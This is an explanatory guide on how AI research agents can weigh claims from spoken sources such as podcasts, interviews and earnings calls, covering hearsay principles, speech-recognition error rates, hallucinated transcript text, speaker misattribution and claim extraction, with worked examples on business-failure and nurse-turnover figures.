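# How research agents should weigh claims from podcasts, interviews and other unverified speech

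## What a recorded statement can and cannot show

A research agent is an AI system that searches for sources, reads them and writes a sourced answer or report. Some of those sources began as speech, such as podcasts, broadcast interviews, court hearings and company earnings calls. People in these settings give figures from memory, misspeak, argue for a side and rarely cite anything, so an agent that finds a useful sentence there has to work out what it can use the sentence for. For example, a guest on a business podcast might say of new companies, "Fifty percent of these firms fail in a year."

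The agent has to determine whether the guest said these words, what the guest meant by them, what grounds the guest had, and whether the claim is true. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, so even a perfect recording establishes only what the guest said.

### From the wording to the truth

An agent usually works from a transcript made by a person or by automatic speech recognition (ASR) software. The librarian Goldin (2026) points out in *Podcast transcripts are an untapped research goldmine* that the largest audio apps now produce transcripts automatically. The software makes mistakes, such as hearing "fifty" as "fifteen", but anyone who has the audio can check it.

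It is harder to establish what the guest meant. A claim is a self-contained statement that evidence could show to be true or false, and the guest has not quite made one. "These firms" refers to something earlier in the conversation, maybe restaurants, maybe start-ups with venture funding. "Fail" could mean going bankrupt, closing for any reason, or never paying back the investors. "In a year" could mean within twelve months of opening or in any given year, and those rates differ a lot. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 20.4 percent of private-sector establishments born in March 2013 were gone a year later. Among those that lasted four years, about 8.5 percent disappeared during the fifth.

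So the guest is wrong on either reading, at least about US businesses in general. Even the information industry, which had the worst first year of any large industry group, lost only about 25 percent. Over five years, though, half is about right. The Bureau counted 50.6 percent of the 2013 establishments still operating in 2018, and Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reports 51.6 percent for firms founded in March 2019. The audio would not show why a real guest made the claim. The guest might well have had the five-year figure in mind and left out the "five", or might have been repeating in good faith what Van Dyke (2025), in *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024*, calls a myth, that half of all businesses fail in their first year.

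In the correction, Van Dyke writes that 20.4 percent of businesses "fail" in the first year, but the Bureau counted only which establishments were still operating, so the 20.4 percent includes profitable shops whose owners closed them and retired. Van Dyke also presents the figures as 2024 data, but they match the Bureau's figures for establishments that started in 2013.

Courts have long considered the basis for what a speaker says. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) contains the US federal rules on out-of-court statements and the drafters' notes, which list perception, memory and narration as the things to weigh in a witness. (Some lawyers add sincerity, which the drafters regard as an aspect of the other three.) An early draft, the Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, asks whether the witness perceived the event or knew of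 it some other way, whether the memory is accurate or the witness has constructed it since, and whether the witness used words in their ordinary sense.

Narration mostly raises the question of meaning again. Perception is harder to assess for the podcast guest, because nobody perceives a failure rate. The guest read the figure, heard it, or generalised from a dozen clients, and the agent would want to know which. Perception would not be a problem if the guest had said "my first company failed within a year".

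Philosophers call what the guest offers testimony, meaning a statement taken as evidence for what it says. They disagree about what counts as testimony. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition, which requires, among other things, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Elizabeth Fricker does not require this. The broader definition suits a research agent better, because the guest's competence is one of the things the agent has to find out. In the philosophers' notation, the agent has to decide whether it can infer "p" from "S said that p".

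Evidence law distinguishes between proving that someone made a statement and proving that the statement is true. A statement made outside the courtroom counts as hearsay only when a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. The rule's drafters cite a case in which a court admitted customers' letters of complaint to show why a car dealer's franchise was cancelled. The letters mattered because customers had sent them, whether or not the complaints were fair. Recordings are very good evidence that something was said. They can establish that a chief executive made a promise, or that an engineer was already talking about a fault in March.

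### What an agent does with the sentence

Most research agents build on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. The simplest systems fetch once and then answer. The more ambitious systems in the survey *Deep Research* (2025) work in a loop. They plan sub-questions, extract evidence from pages, tables and charts, and have to manage conflicts between sources before they write.

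*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a minimal formal model of a research agent, which can search, fetch or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the content of a page. The agent collects evidence in a pool D and writes its report r from D and the question q, so r = f(q, D). The benchmark scores reports on how well their facts are grounded in D, how well they reconcile the sources in D, and how completely they do the task in q.

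A report is grounded if the sources in its pool support it, so a pool that contains only one person's remarks can ground a false statement as easily as a true one. If the pool includes the transcript but not the Bureau's table, a report that repeats the guest's claim that half of new firms fail in a year is well grounded. Checking for consistency across sources helps only if the agent has fetched another source.

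Attribution, which means telling the reader who made a claim, where and when, is an easy way to report an unverified claim accurately. "A guest on this podcast said in March that half of these firms fail in a year" is true as long as the wording and the date are right, but it does little to help a reader who wants to know how many firms fail.

### What "unverified" means

A statement is unverified here if nobody responsible for checking it has done so. It may still be true. An editor who cut an episode for length and sound has not verified the statements in it, because checking the figures was not part of the job.

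Most factual claims on podcasts never reach a fact-checker, according to *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026). The paper gives no count, but its method makes the statement plausible. The researchers wanted spoken claims with known truth values but judged it too expensive to have experts label long podcast audio. They instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 1,000 short dialogues around political claims that human fact-checkers had already rated.

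Spoken sources differ a good deal in how much checking they get. An unedited chat show usually gets none, and the host may know no better than the guest whether a figure is right. A live interview is somewhat better because a prepared interviewer can object on the spot, but only from what they already know, and nobody can look up a claim before the audience hears it.

A fact-checked narrative podcast has a script, which a checker can fully verify line by line before release. But the label "narrative podcast" doesn't guarantee that the show employed a checker.

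On a company earnings call, executives normally read prepared remarks that lawyers and finance staff have reviewed, then improvise answers to analysts. US securities law penalises materially false statements to investors, but it protects forecasts fairly generously when the company labels them as forecasts and adds warnings, so forecasts are less reliable in both parts of the call. Companies are careful about their own numbers, but an executive's passing claim that half of all new firms fail in a year is about as reliable as the same claim from a podcast guest.

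Sworn testimony is harder to place on the scale. The witness ideally speaks under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. The hearsay drafters put most weight on cross-examination, though they describe confidence in it as "the belief, or perhaps hope" that it exposes faults of perception, memory and narration. These safeguards help test what the witness saw or did. They add little to a statistic the witness once read, which an opposing lawyer could well object to as hearsay. For a number like the guest's, a reasonable order from least to most checking is chat show, live interview, sworn testimony and fact-checked podcast. An earnings call belongs near the top only for the company's own accounts. For an event the speaker witnessed, sworn testimony probably belongs at the top.

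None of this justifies throwing out weaker evidence. The same drafters considered admitting only testimony given under all three ideal conditions and remarked that no one advocates it. When the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, they wrote, "only clear folly" would dictate always doing without.

### What speech lacks and what it offers

Speakers can't attach a link or footnote to the sentence that needs one, as writers can. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026), a position paper on podcasts, voice notes and live streams, makes this point and adds that people in conversation build a claim over several turns, with hedges, challenges and corrections, so the first mention is rarely the final form. Writers revise before publication, and the reader sees only the result. When a podcast guest corrects a mistake ten minutes later by saying "sorry, five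 years", the wrong sentence is still in the transcript, where a search can find it without the correction.

Some shows partly make up for this. Goldin writes that the most rigorous ones list in the episode notes every study and book that came up. An agent should look there first. Such a list doesn't match sources to statements, so the agent still has to work out which study, if any, each statement refers to.

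Speech often includes things that print leaves out. Goldin mentions the scientist who spends an hour on the false starts behind a published result, and the working knowledge of surgeons, engineers and negotiators who will never write it down. A researcher can also discuss a finding in the week it comes out. Goldin is an enthusiast and measures none of this, but it seems right as a description of long interviews. People also admit things in conversation that they would seldom put in a press release, such as having nearly missed payroll twice.

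Follow-up questions may be the most useful part of an interview for checking claims. An interviewer can ask a guest where a number came from, which a reader cannot do with an article. If the guest answers "some government table, I think", the agent at least knows where to look.

### The usual faults

The guest's sentence could have faults that are typical of spoken sources. The guest said "fifty percent" confidently, with no "about" and no source, but may have had little evidence for it. The guest may also have known the five-year rate and misspoken by saying "a year".

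Or it could be partisan framing, which is the fault that looking up the number may not catch. Suppose a guest who sells insolvency advice says that nearly two thirds of new businesses are gone within ten years. Another guest, who sells franchises, says that about four in five get through their first year. Both are right about the 2013 establishments, and both could be reading from the same Bureau of Labor Statistics table. Each has picked the row that helps sales. (Outright falsehood is common enough too, at least in politics, where a 2023 analysis by Wirtschafter found frequent false or unsubstantiated claims on leading US podcasts.)

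### Whether the recording is genuine

Weighing a guest's claim assumes that there was a guest and that the recording is authentic, meaning that it is what it appears to be. Agents now have practical reasons to check this first. Podnews, in *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026), reported in November on one producer who makes more than 2,000 podcasts a day with AI, each roughly three minutes long. None disclose the use of AI. The producer's sports network has AI hosts, mispronounced names and factual errors in almost every episode.

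If an AI host states that half of new firms fail within a year, there is no person whose grounds for the claim the agent could examine. The agent can still look up the number, but it should not write "the host said" in a way that implies the claim comes from someone with business experience.

Chun and colleagues hold that a clip of a cloned voice making a correct statement should still count as true, and that a separate detector should flag the voice. They are right about truth, but often the speaker's word is the only evidence the agent has. If the voice is fake, the agent is left with only an anonymous assertion that may happen to be correct.

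The US federal courts also treat deepfakes as a matter of authenticity. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that few courts have faced them; in a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had. As of May 2026, the committee was holding a draft rule, 901(c), in reserve. Under the draft, a party who claims a recording is an AI fabrication must first produce evidence that could support such a finding. The party offering the recording must then show that it is more likely authentic than not.

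An agent could sensibly use that order of proof. It would accept an ordinary episode of a known show without further inquiry, and seek positive confirmation, such as the same episode on the show's own feed, once it had a specific reason for doubt. However, the low number of court cases is little reassurance when an agent reads whatever a search returns. The agent also has to look for reasons to doubt by itself, whereas in court an opponent has every motive to find them.

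## Wrong numbers and names: slips of the tongue and transcription errors

An authentic recording can still give an agent the wrong figure, because the speaker may have misspoken or the software may have transcribed the number incorrectly. These mistakes look the same in a transcript. Listening to the audio exposes a transcription error but not a slip of the tongue, because the speaker did say the wrong word.

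### When the speaker says the wrong number

The accuracy checklist for journalists from NPR, the US public radio network, includes the line "Don't say 'millions' if it's 'billions'" and a reminder to learn the difference between a percentage and a percentage point. Katie Sanders, as managing editor of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also warned about confusing millions and billions in an interview with Poynter, the journalism institute that owns the site. This advice comes from newsroom experience, without data on how often the mistake happens. But it is meant for journalists, who have editors and can look things up before they publish, and a podcast guest usually has neither advantage.

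A mix-up between millions and billions is fairly easy to catch because the figure is off by a factor of a thousand. Before looking anything up, an agent can divide the cost of a US federal programme by the country's population of roughly 340 million. A $340 million programme costs about $1 per person, and a $340 billion programme costs about $1,000 per person.

Other slips produce figures that are wrong but plausible. If a rate goes from 10 percent to 15 percent, it has risen by five percentage points, or by 50 percent. A speaker who says it "went up five percent" has described a rise to 10.5 percent. A government that commits $20 billion over ten years spends about $2 billion a year, and a speaker who has read both numbers may give the ten-year total as the annual figure. Speakers may also give a figure from the wrong year, as when Van Dyke presented 2013 business data as 2024 data.

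A wrong base for a percentage is harder to notice. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, 8.5 percent of the establishments that had lasted four years closed in their fifth. Those closures were 4.7 percent of all the establishments that started, because about 55.3 percent lasted four years (50.6 ÷ 0.915) and 50.6 percent lasted five. A guest could quote either 8.5 or 4.7 as the percentage that close in year five, and either can be right, depending on whether the guest means a share of the four-year survivors or of the original group.

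Rounding is mostly harmless, and listeners allow for it. The linguist Manfred Krifka argued in the 2000s that people tend to take round numbers as approximate and non-round ones as more exact, so "fifty percent" covers a wider range than "forty-eight percent". An agent should do the same and accept a spoken "half" for 49.4 percent. It should also avoid converting rounded figures back into precise ones. If a speaker turns 15 percent into "one in seven" and the agent writes "14.3 percent", the agent has added precision the speaker didn't give. Rounding does more damage when it always goes in the same direction. Sanders describes people who learn one fact, go on the air, get carried away and exaggerate. In this way, 46 percent could become "about half", then "half", then "most".

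Research on speech errors suggests which slips to expect. Linguists such as Victoria Fromkin, who analysed collections of everyday slips from around 1970, found that a wrong word usually belongs to the same grammatical class as the intended one and often resembles it in meaning or sound. "Million" and "billion" are similar in both. Numbers may also fall into finer classes. In 1986 Michael McCloskey and colleagues described a patient with brain damage who, when reading numerals aloud, mostly replaced a teen with another teen and a multiple of ten with another multiple of ten. If healthy speakers do the same, they are more likely to say "fifty" for "sixty" than for "fifteen". But this evidence comes from one patient, and the similar sound of "fifteen" and "fifty" makes that slip more likely.

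### What the word error rate counts

A standard measure of transcription errors is the word error rate (WER), which compares a transcript with a reference transcript, usually one that a person has made or corrected. It counts wrong words (substitutions, S), missing words (deletions, D) and extra words (insertions, I). If the reference has N words, then WER = (S + D + I) / N.

The guest's sentence from the previous section, "Fifty percent of these firms fail in a year", has nine words. Four faulty transcripts of it would score as follows.

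| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty percent of these firms fail in year | 1 deletion | 1/9 = 11% |
| Fifteen percent of these firms fail in a year | 1 substitution | 1/9 = 11% |
| Fifty percent of these firms never fail in a year | 1 insertion | 1/9 = 11% |
| Fifteen percent of the firms fail in year | 2 substitutions, 1 deletion | 3/9 = 33% |

The missing "a" in the top row does no harm, while "fifteen" and "never" each ruin the claim, yet all three errors give the same word error rate (WER) of 11 percent. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests how well recognisers recover exact values such as amounts and file paths. It starts from the same criticism of WER, that a lost article and a changed digit can count about equally.

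The best transcription systems now have low word error rates. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports that OpenAI's current model for recorded audio has a rate of 3.31 percent, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that some competitors have lower rates. But an hour of talk at 180 words a minute is 10,800 words, so a rate of 3.31 percent means more than 350 errors. Conversation is also harder to transcribe than most test material. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives the best error rates on one public leaderboard as around 2 percent for read speech and 5 to 12 percent for spontaneous speech.

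### Why a low rate can hide wrong names and numbers

Names and numbers are a small part of what people say, so a recogniser can get many of them wrong without raising its word error rate (WER) much. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed 106 scripted English messages, all read aloud by one member of the team, to eleven recognisers in October and early November 2026. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the widest gap, getting 81.4 percent of the name words right against 91.1 percent of the other words. That 9.7-point gap is about 18 extra errors (0.097 × 183), which adds less than 0.2 points to the WER. A recogniser that got every name wrong and everything else right would have a WER of 1.7 percent, lower than any system in the test.

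The gap is less certain than the arithmetic, because only Deepgram's gap remained clear after the researchers corrected for making thirteen comparisons. In the recordings from a quiet room, no system's gap remained clear. The researchers also ran Deepgram without the option that lets users supply expected vocabulary.

Word error rate can also exaggerate number errors. Mansoor and colleagues scored text as written, so "seven" in place of "7" counted as an error. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68 percent of the numbers written as digits in the script, which is a nuisance in an email but does not mislead anyone.

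An average also doesn't show how errors cluster. In a message of eleven sentences of similar length, a word error rate of 9 percent could mean that one word in every eleven is wrong, or that ten sentences are perfect and one is missing. Two AssemblyAI models each cut the last three or more words from 4 of the 16 whispered recordings, and a cut-off ending leaves no visible gap in the text. If the missing words are "sorry, five years", the agent reads the uncorrected figure in a sentence that looks complete.

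Some recognisers also remove self-corrections on purpose. On quiet English recordings, turning on the clean-up setting in Google's Gemini lowered its error rate against the script from 6.9 to 3.9 percent, but raised its error rate against what the reader actually said from 3.7 to 4.6 percent. Someone dictating an email probably wants this clean-up. An agent quoting someone needs the verbatim version, and often can't tell which version it has.

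Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's open speech recogniser Whisper, on real conversation. They transcribed five-minute extracts from thirteen young men in Bradford and Leicester, each recorded with his own microphone in a quiet room, and found 1,341 errors, around 10 percent of the content. Substitutions made up 59 percent of the errors, deletions 37 percent and insertions 4 percent. They counted a misheard phrase as one error, so "some of us" for "summer's" is one mistake here but would count as three in a word error rate.

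About 88 percent of the substitutions changed the meaning. Many produced nonsense, which readers can at least notice. The more worrying ones, 26.5 percent of all substitutions, made sense and sounded like the original but meant something else. There were roughly 210 of these, or about sixteen in each five-minute extract. "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". The software transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16, and one of its errors was "Brazil". It also changed "York" to "New York", which a spelling check would not catch.

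The sample is narrow, and the best current systems would probably do better. But the study is the closest of these to an unscripted interview, and the finding about plausible errors matters more to an agent than the exact rate.

The clearest comparison for numbers comes from simulated meetings. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated business meetings with synthetic voices, so they knew exactly what each speaker had said, and tested two commercial systems on 238 of them. From the audio alone, the OpenAI system had a word error rate (WER) of 16.2 percent and recovered 68 percent of the numbers and dates, while the Gemini system had a WER of 9.9 percent and recovered 96 percent. The OpenAI system's WER was about 1.6 times as high, but it missed eight times as many numbers and dates.

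The researchers also sorted the differences between the OpenAI transcripts and the reference into six classes. Names, numbers and dates, and technical terms together made up about two thirds of the differences. The researchers warn that figures from synthetic speech do not carry over to natural recordings, so the comparison between the systems is more useful than either figure.

Numbers and names are hard to transcribe partly because of how speech recognition works. Harrington and colleagues explain that the software uses the sounds to predict the most probable sequence of words. With an ordinary word, the rest of the sentence rules out most alternatives. But in "fifty percent of these firms", "fifteen" would fit just as well, so the software depends almost entirely on a short stretch of sound. An unfamiliar surname is even harder because it may have rarely appeared in the software's training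 data.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks, and Altinok (2025) notes in *Mind the Gap* that a long number split across two chunks can come out as two separate numbers. A figure that is ten times too large may also be a transcription error rather than the speaker's mistake. In *SpeakPay* (2026), researchers adapted Whisper to Nepali financial speech, and the model got exactly one numeral wrong in 25 of 60 test utterances. Its most common mistake was to add or drop trailing zeros, as in 50000 for 5000. That model was weak overall, so its error rate is no guide to English.

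When Porada and colleagues gave the OpenAI system background material (slides, emails, names and voice samples), it recovered 88 percent of numbers and dates instead of 68 percent, while its word error rate fell only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent. An agent could use episode notes and a guest list in the same way. But OpenAI's developer guide, *Speech to text*, advises checking that keyword hints do not make unspoken terms appear. If an agent supplies "15 percent" as a hint because it has seen that figure in a table, the new transcript is poor evidence that the speaker said it.

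### Text that nobody spoke

Some speech recognisers write whole sentences that are not in the audio. In the best-known study, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive on the language disorder aphasia, through Whisper. Zolkepli (2026) recounts in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that around 1 percent of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and that 38 percent of these inventions were harmful in some way, for instance by adding violence or false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for longer.

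*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found that Whisper had invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one of these, an interview in which a woman recounted her mother's death, Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much". Someone reading only the transcript would have little reason to doubt that line.

According to Zolkepli, Whisper invents text because part of it is a language model, which writes fluent, likely text even when the audio gives it little information. In his tests, the large-v3 version produced words for 26 of 42 clips of plain room noise (61.9 percent) and for 97 percent of 600 music clips. Other studies report lower rates. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3 percent for the same version on non-speech audio. The rate depends heavily on which clips are tested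 and whether a lone full stop counts as output.

Rates on actual speech are far lower. Zolkepli searched existing collections for runaway repetition and for words transcribed where there was no speech, and found these errors in 0.41 percent of podcast and YouTube clips and 0.39 percent of earnings-call clips. However, the podcast clips had already been cut to the parts with speech. A full episode also has theme music, advertising breaks and silences, where a stray sentence in the transcript deserves distrust. Harrington and colleagues, whose recordings were clean speech, found only one such error, a fifteen-word utterance that appeared twice.

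Salama (2025) reported in *Updates for developers building with voice* that a newer OpenAI model produced about 90 percent fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in the company's internal test with noise and silence. OpenAI now recommends an even later model and will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027. But the open version remains popular. Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month, and old transcripts stay online even if their publishers have since changed software. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found the same fault in three other recognisers, which wrote text for 25 to 29 percent of files that contained only noise.

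Suppressing invented text can also remove real speech, so a transcript with no invented sentences may still be missing things people said. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper that produced text for only 16.7 percent of room-noise clips, but it recovered just 41.1 percent of phrases people had actually spoken, compared with 69.8 percent for the model it was based on. His own retrained version did better on both measures. When Mansoor and colleagues added a filter to drop seemingly silent audio before it reached Whisper, the word error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1 to 51.4 percent.

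### Words given to the wrong speaker

Diarization, the automatic division of a recording by speaker, can attribute correctly transcribed words to the wrong person, an error that WER normally ignores. If a host asks, "So half of them fail in a year?" and the guest replies, "In five years, yes," software that merges the two turns or swaps the labels makes the guest appear to assert the one-year figure they were correcting. Chun and colleagues note that laughter, music and overlapping speech make the boundaries between speakers harder to find, and these are common in lively interviews.

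Besides finding the boundaries, the software must put a name to each voice. Porada and colleagues measured how consistently the two systems gave the same person the same name across a series of meetings. From audio alone, the rates were 22 percent for the OpenAI system and 27 percent for Gemini. With voice samples and a list of names, they rose to 48 and 35 percent. The OpenAI system called one employee, Devon Ashby, "Bevan" in one meeting and "Devin" in another two days later. It also gave a task to "Ryan" in a meeting where nobody had that name.

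It is easier to tell who is speaking in a transcript of a two-person podcast than in transcripts of a series of staff meetings, especially if the host introduces the guest. But an agent should still check the speaker label before it attributes a contested sentence. The content often helps, since the person who says "in my clinic" is presumably the doctor. For a short exchange, it is better to check the audio, because the transcript may merge two people's words into one turn that reads like one person's speech.

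### Why the recogniser's confidence score is not enough

Many speech recognisers can give each word a score between 0 and 1, meant to reflect the probability that the word is right. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested these scores with nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. Words with higher scores were more likely to be correct, but the scores were poor at picking out particular errors, so an agent can't rely on checking only the low-scoring words.

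For each transcript, the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best, which a user could not do without already knowing the errors. Even then, the flags caught 36 to 64 percent of the wrong words they could have caught, depending on the system, and only 41 to 55 percent of flagged words were wrong. At Whisper's average rates, for every 100 wrong words, the flags would catch about 54 and raise nearly 60 false alarms. Missing words had no score, so the researchers had to leave out 7,489 of them.

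Highlighting doubtful words did not help people either. Thirty-six German speakers corrected transcripts while the audio played once. They removed about 47 percent of the errors without highlighting, 48 percent with some highlighting and 45 percent with a lot. The systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score better.

Even better confidence scores would not tell an agent whether a number is correct, because they measure only how well the transcribed word matches the sound. If a guest clearly says "fifty" but means "fifteen", a perfect recogniser gives "fifty" a score near 1. A low score on a number is a good reason to listen to the clip, but when the number matters, the clip is worth checking even if the score is high. Transcripts on podcast web pages seldom include scores anyway.

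### A worked case: "fifty percent" against a table's 15 percent

Suppose an agent is studying staff turnover at a hospital. In an interview transcript, the director of nursing says, "Fifty percent of our nurses left last year." The hospital's published staffing table gives 15 percent. At least five explanations could account for the difference.

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the others |
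|---|---|
| Recognition error: the director said "fifteen" | The clip has "fifteen", and a second, unrelated recogniser agrees |
| Slip: the director said "fifty" and meant "fifteen" | The clip has "fifty", but later turns or the director's other statements fit 15 |
| False belief: the director thinks the figure is 50 | The clip has "fifty", and the director uses or reasons from 50 elsewhere |
| Different quantity: the two figures measure different things | The table's definitions cover other staff, another period or another kind of departure |
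| Wrong table: it is out of date, misprinted or about another hospital | The title, date, notes and underlying counts do not fit the 15 percent or the claim |

The agent should check the clip first, because this takes little effort and settles the most. However, Harrington and colleagues cite research in which an existing transcript changed what listeners heard, and the researchers themselves missed errors in their first rounds of checking, despite extensive phonetic training. In a pilot study by Harrington and a colleague, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns. So the agent should have a new speech recogniser transcribe the few seconds around the number, without showing it the old transcript or the table.

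The second recogniser should also be a different kind of system. Several newer models were trained on Whisper's transcripts, according to Zolkepli, and may make similar errors. Mansoor and colleagues found that all eleven systems had a word error rate above 30 percent on 21 of 220 non-English clips. Agreement between two recognisers is weaker evidence when both are likely to fail on the same audio.

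If the clip has "fifteen", the conflict is resolved. If it has "fifty", the agent should read on, partly because speakers often correct themselves later in a conversation. A later remark like "So we had to replace one nurse in seven" fits 15 percent and points to a slip, while "Half the faces on the wards were new" fits 50 and makes a slip unlikely. The director's statements elsewhere can also help. A slide with "15%" from a board meeting that month would suggest a slip, while an article in which the director wrote "half our nurses" would suggest a settled belief. Neither is conclusive, because the director may have changed their mind or someone else may have prepared the slide.

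The director's figure may also be correct for a different period or group. If 15 percent of the remaining nurses leave each year, 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent, of the original group will have left after four years. A director who had read that half the nurses left over four years could easily have said "last year" by mistake. The fifty percent might also refer to newly qualified nurses, or include nurses who moved to another ward, whom a table of resignations would leave out. An agent that has read only the headline percentage, and not the notes under the table, has not really checked the claim.

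The problem can also lie in the table, which may cover the year before the one the director meant, or a sister hospital with a similar name. If the table gives counts, the agent can redo the division. With a staff of 600, 90 departures is 15 percent and 300 departures is 50 percent. If the counts don't match the printed percentage, that would be a reason to doubt the table before doubting the speaker.

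When the audio is no longer available, the agent can still use the later turns, the other statements and the definitions, but it may be unable to tell a recognition error from a slip of the tongue. It must not change "fifty" to "fifteen" because the table has 15, and then cite the director in support of the table. If it mentions the spoken figure, it should say that the transcript has "fifty" and that the error may have come from the speaker or the software.

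## Recovering the claim from the conversation

Even a transcript with every word and speaker right can mislead an agent that takes one sentence out of it. Brookings' *Appendices for Podcast Project* (2023), the method notes for a study of false claims on podcasts, include an example. The study used software to compare stretches of transcript with claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and kept matches with a similarity score of at least 0.5 out of 1. The claim that people can buy whatever they want at a gun show with no background check scored 0.781 against one episode, in which the host repeated it almost word for word and then added "no thats completely a lie".

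Speakers also say many things they do not assert. A consultant who says "suppose half your nurses quit tomorrow" has made no claim about nurses, but a search on staff turnover could well return "half your nurses quit". A host's leading question ("So half of them fail, right?") puts a figure into the transcript that the guest may never accept. Most of the evidence for irony is in the voice. In their position paper on audio platforms, Chun and colleagues cite research in which people who could not hear the tone often took sarcasm literally.

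### From six lines to a claim record

Sometimes no single sentence contains the claim, because the speakers build it together. Here is an invented podcast conversation with a restaurant owner.

| Line | Time | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12:04 | Host | You've just opened your third place. Don't most of them go under in the first year? |
| 2 | 12:10 | Guest | People always say nine in ten restaurants go under. That's rubbish. |
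| 3 | 12:15 | Host | So what is it, half? |
| 4 | 12:17 | Guest | About that, yeah. I got it from a government table, I think. |
| 5 | 12:23 | Host | Half, in a year. Lovely business to be in. |
| 6 | 21:40 | Guest | Sorry, going back to that number, it's five years, not one. |

A search for restaurant failure rates would probably return line 2, where the guest mentions a figure only to reject it. The guest's own claim is in line 4, which doesn't mention a figure, restaurants or a time period.

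The agent first has to decide who asserts what. The host asks questions in lines 1 and 3 and jokes in line 5. In line 4 the guest accepts the host's "half", so the figure is the guest's claim even though only the host has said it. A "yeah" isn't always agreement, since people also say it to show they are listening, but "About that" answers the question directly.

The next step is decontextualization, which means rewriting a statement so that a reader can understand it without the conversation. "That" in line 4 refers to "half" in line 3, "it" in line 3 refers to the share that go under, and the period comes from line 1. The rewritten claim is "About half of restaurants go under in their first year." The agent should leave "go under" as it is, because the phrase is as vague as "fail" and nothing in the conversation makes it more precise.

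The guest's "about" qualifies the number, and "I think" qualifies the source. The guest seems fairly sure of the figure but unsure where it came from, so an agent that writes "the guest thinks it may be half" wrongly presents doubt about the source as doubt about the figure.

Finally, the agent reads to the end of the episode. In line 6, "that number" refers to something the host said more than nine minutes earlier, and the guest changes one year to five. The finished claim record looks like this.

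| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "About that, yeah. I got it from a government table, I think." (answering "So what is it, half?") |
| Standalone claim | About half of restaurants go under within five years of opening |
| Speaker | The guest, by name |
| Role | Guest; owns three restaurants |
| Hedge | "About", on the figure; "I think", on the source |
| Stated source | A government table, not named |
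| Timestamp | 12:17 |
| Later repair | 21:40: "it's five years, not one" |

The agent has to keep the guest's exact words and its own standalone version of the claim in separate fields, because the guest said only the first. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a system that keeps the same separation when summarising several news articles at once. A language model writes each claim and copies the words that support it. Because models are unreliable at reporting where a quotation appears in the source, the system finds it by string matching, and it drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find. Guan reports that this cut the time people needed to verify a claim by a factor of 3.4.

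Finding the quotation does not prove that the claim follows from it. One failure Guan lists is a wrong filler, where the model restores a person, time or place incorrectly. The restaurant owner never named a country, for example, so an agent that writes "US restaurants" is guessing. It is better to leave the country out of the claim and look for it elsewhere in the episode. Guan also warns that a quotation can match a different occurrence of the same words. This is a bigger problem in speech, where someone may say "about that, yeah" five times in an hour. It is one reason to keep the timestamp.

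Implicit claims are riskier still. *CIG* (2026), a study of deliberative discussions, prompts a model to extract each claim along with the speaker, the person addressed and the turn, and to include claims that a listener "would confidently infer". From the restaurant conversation, a listener might infer that the owner thinks the trade is safer than its reputation suggests. This inference may help an agent follow the argument, but the agent should not report it as something the owner said.

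The speaker field depends on diarization, and the audio models that *M3-SLU* (2025) tested, such as GPT-4o-Audio, could not reliably match utterances to speakers.

### Which statements an agent can check

A research agent doesn't need to keep a record of most of what people say on podcasts, and claim detection is the task of finding the statements it should record. Setty and Becker (2025), in *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts*, had crowdworkers label sentences from seven podcast episodes on news, politics and health. The workers marked 300 sentences (about 15 percent) as check-worthy and 1,660 as not. The check-worthy share was similar for politics (16 percent) and health (14 percent).

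| Category | Example from the annotation guide | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable: numerical claim | "80% of people are unhappy with the government." | 188 |
| Checkable: factual description | "She won the London Marathon last year." | 83 |
| Checkable: cause and effect | "Smoking causes cancer." | 19 |
| Checkable: quotation | President Roosevelt said, "Ich bin ein Berliner." | 10 |
| Not checkable: emotion or opinion | "I love how the tulips look in spring." | 402 |
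| Not checkable: personal experience | "I passed four empty buses yesterday." | 328 |
| Not checkable: non-factual statement | "How are you?" | 326 |
| Not checkable: broadcast details | "Welcome to the show, I'm John Smith." | 306 |
| Not checkable: prediction | "Elon Musk will visit Mars." | 60 |

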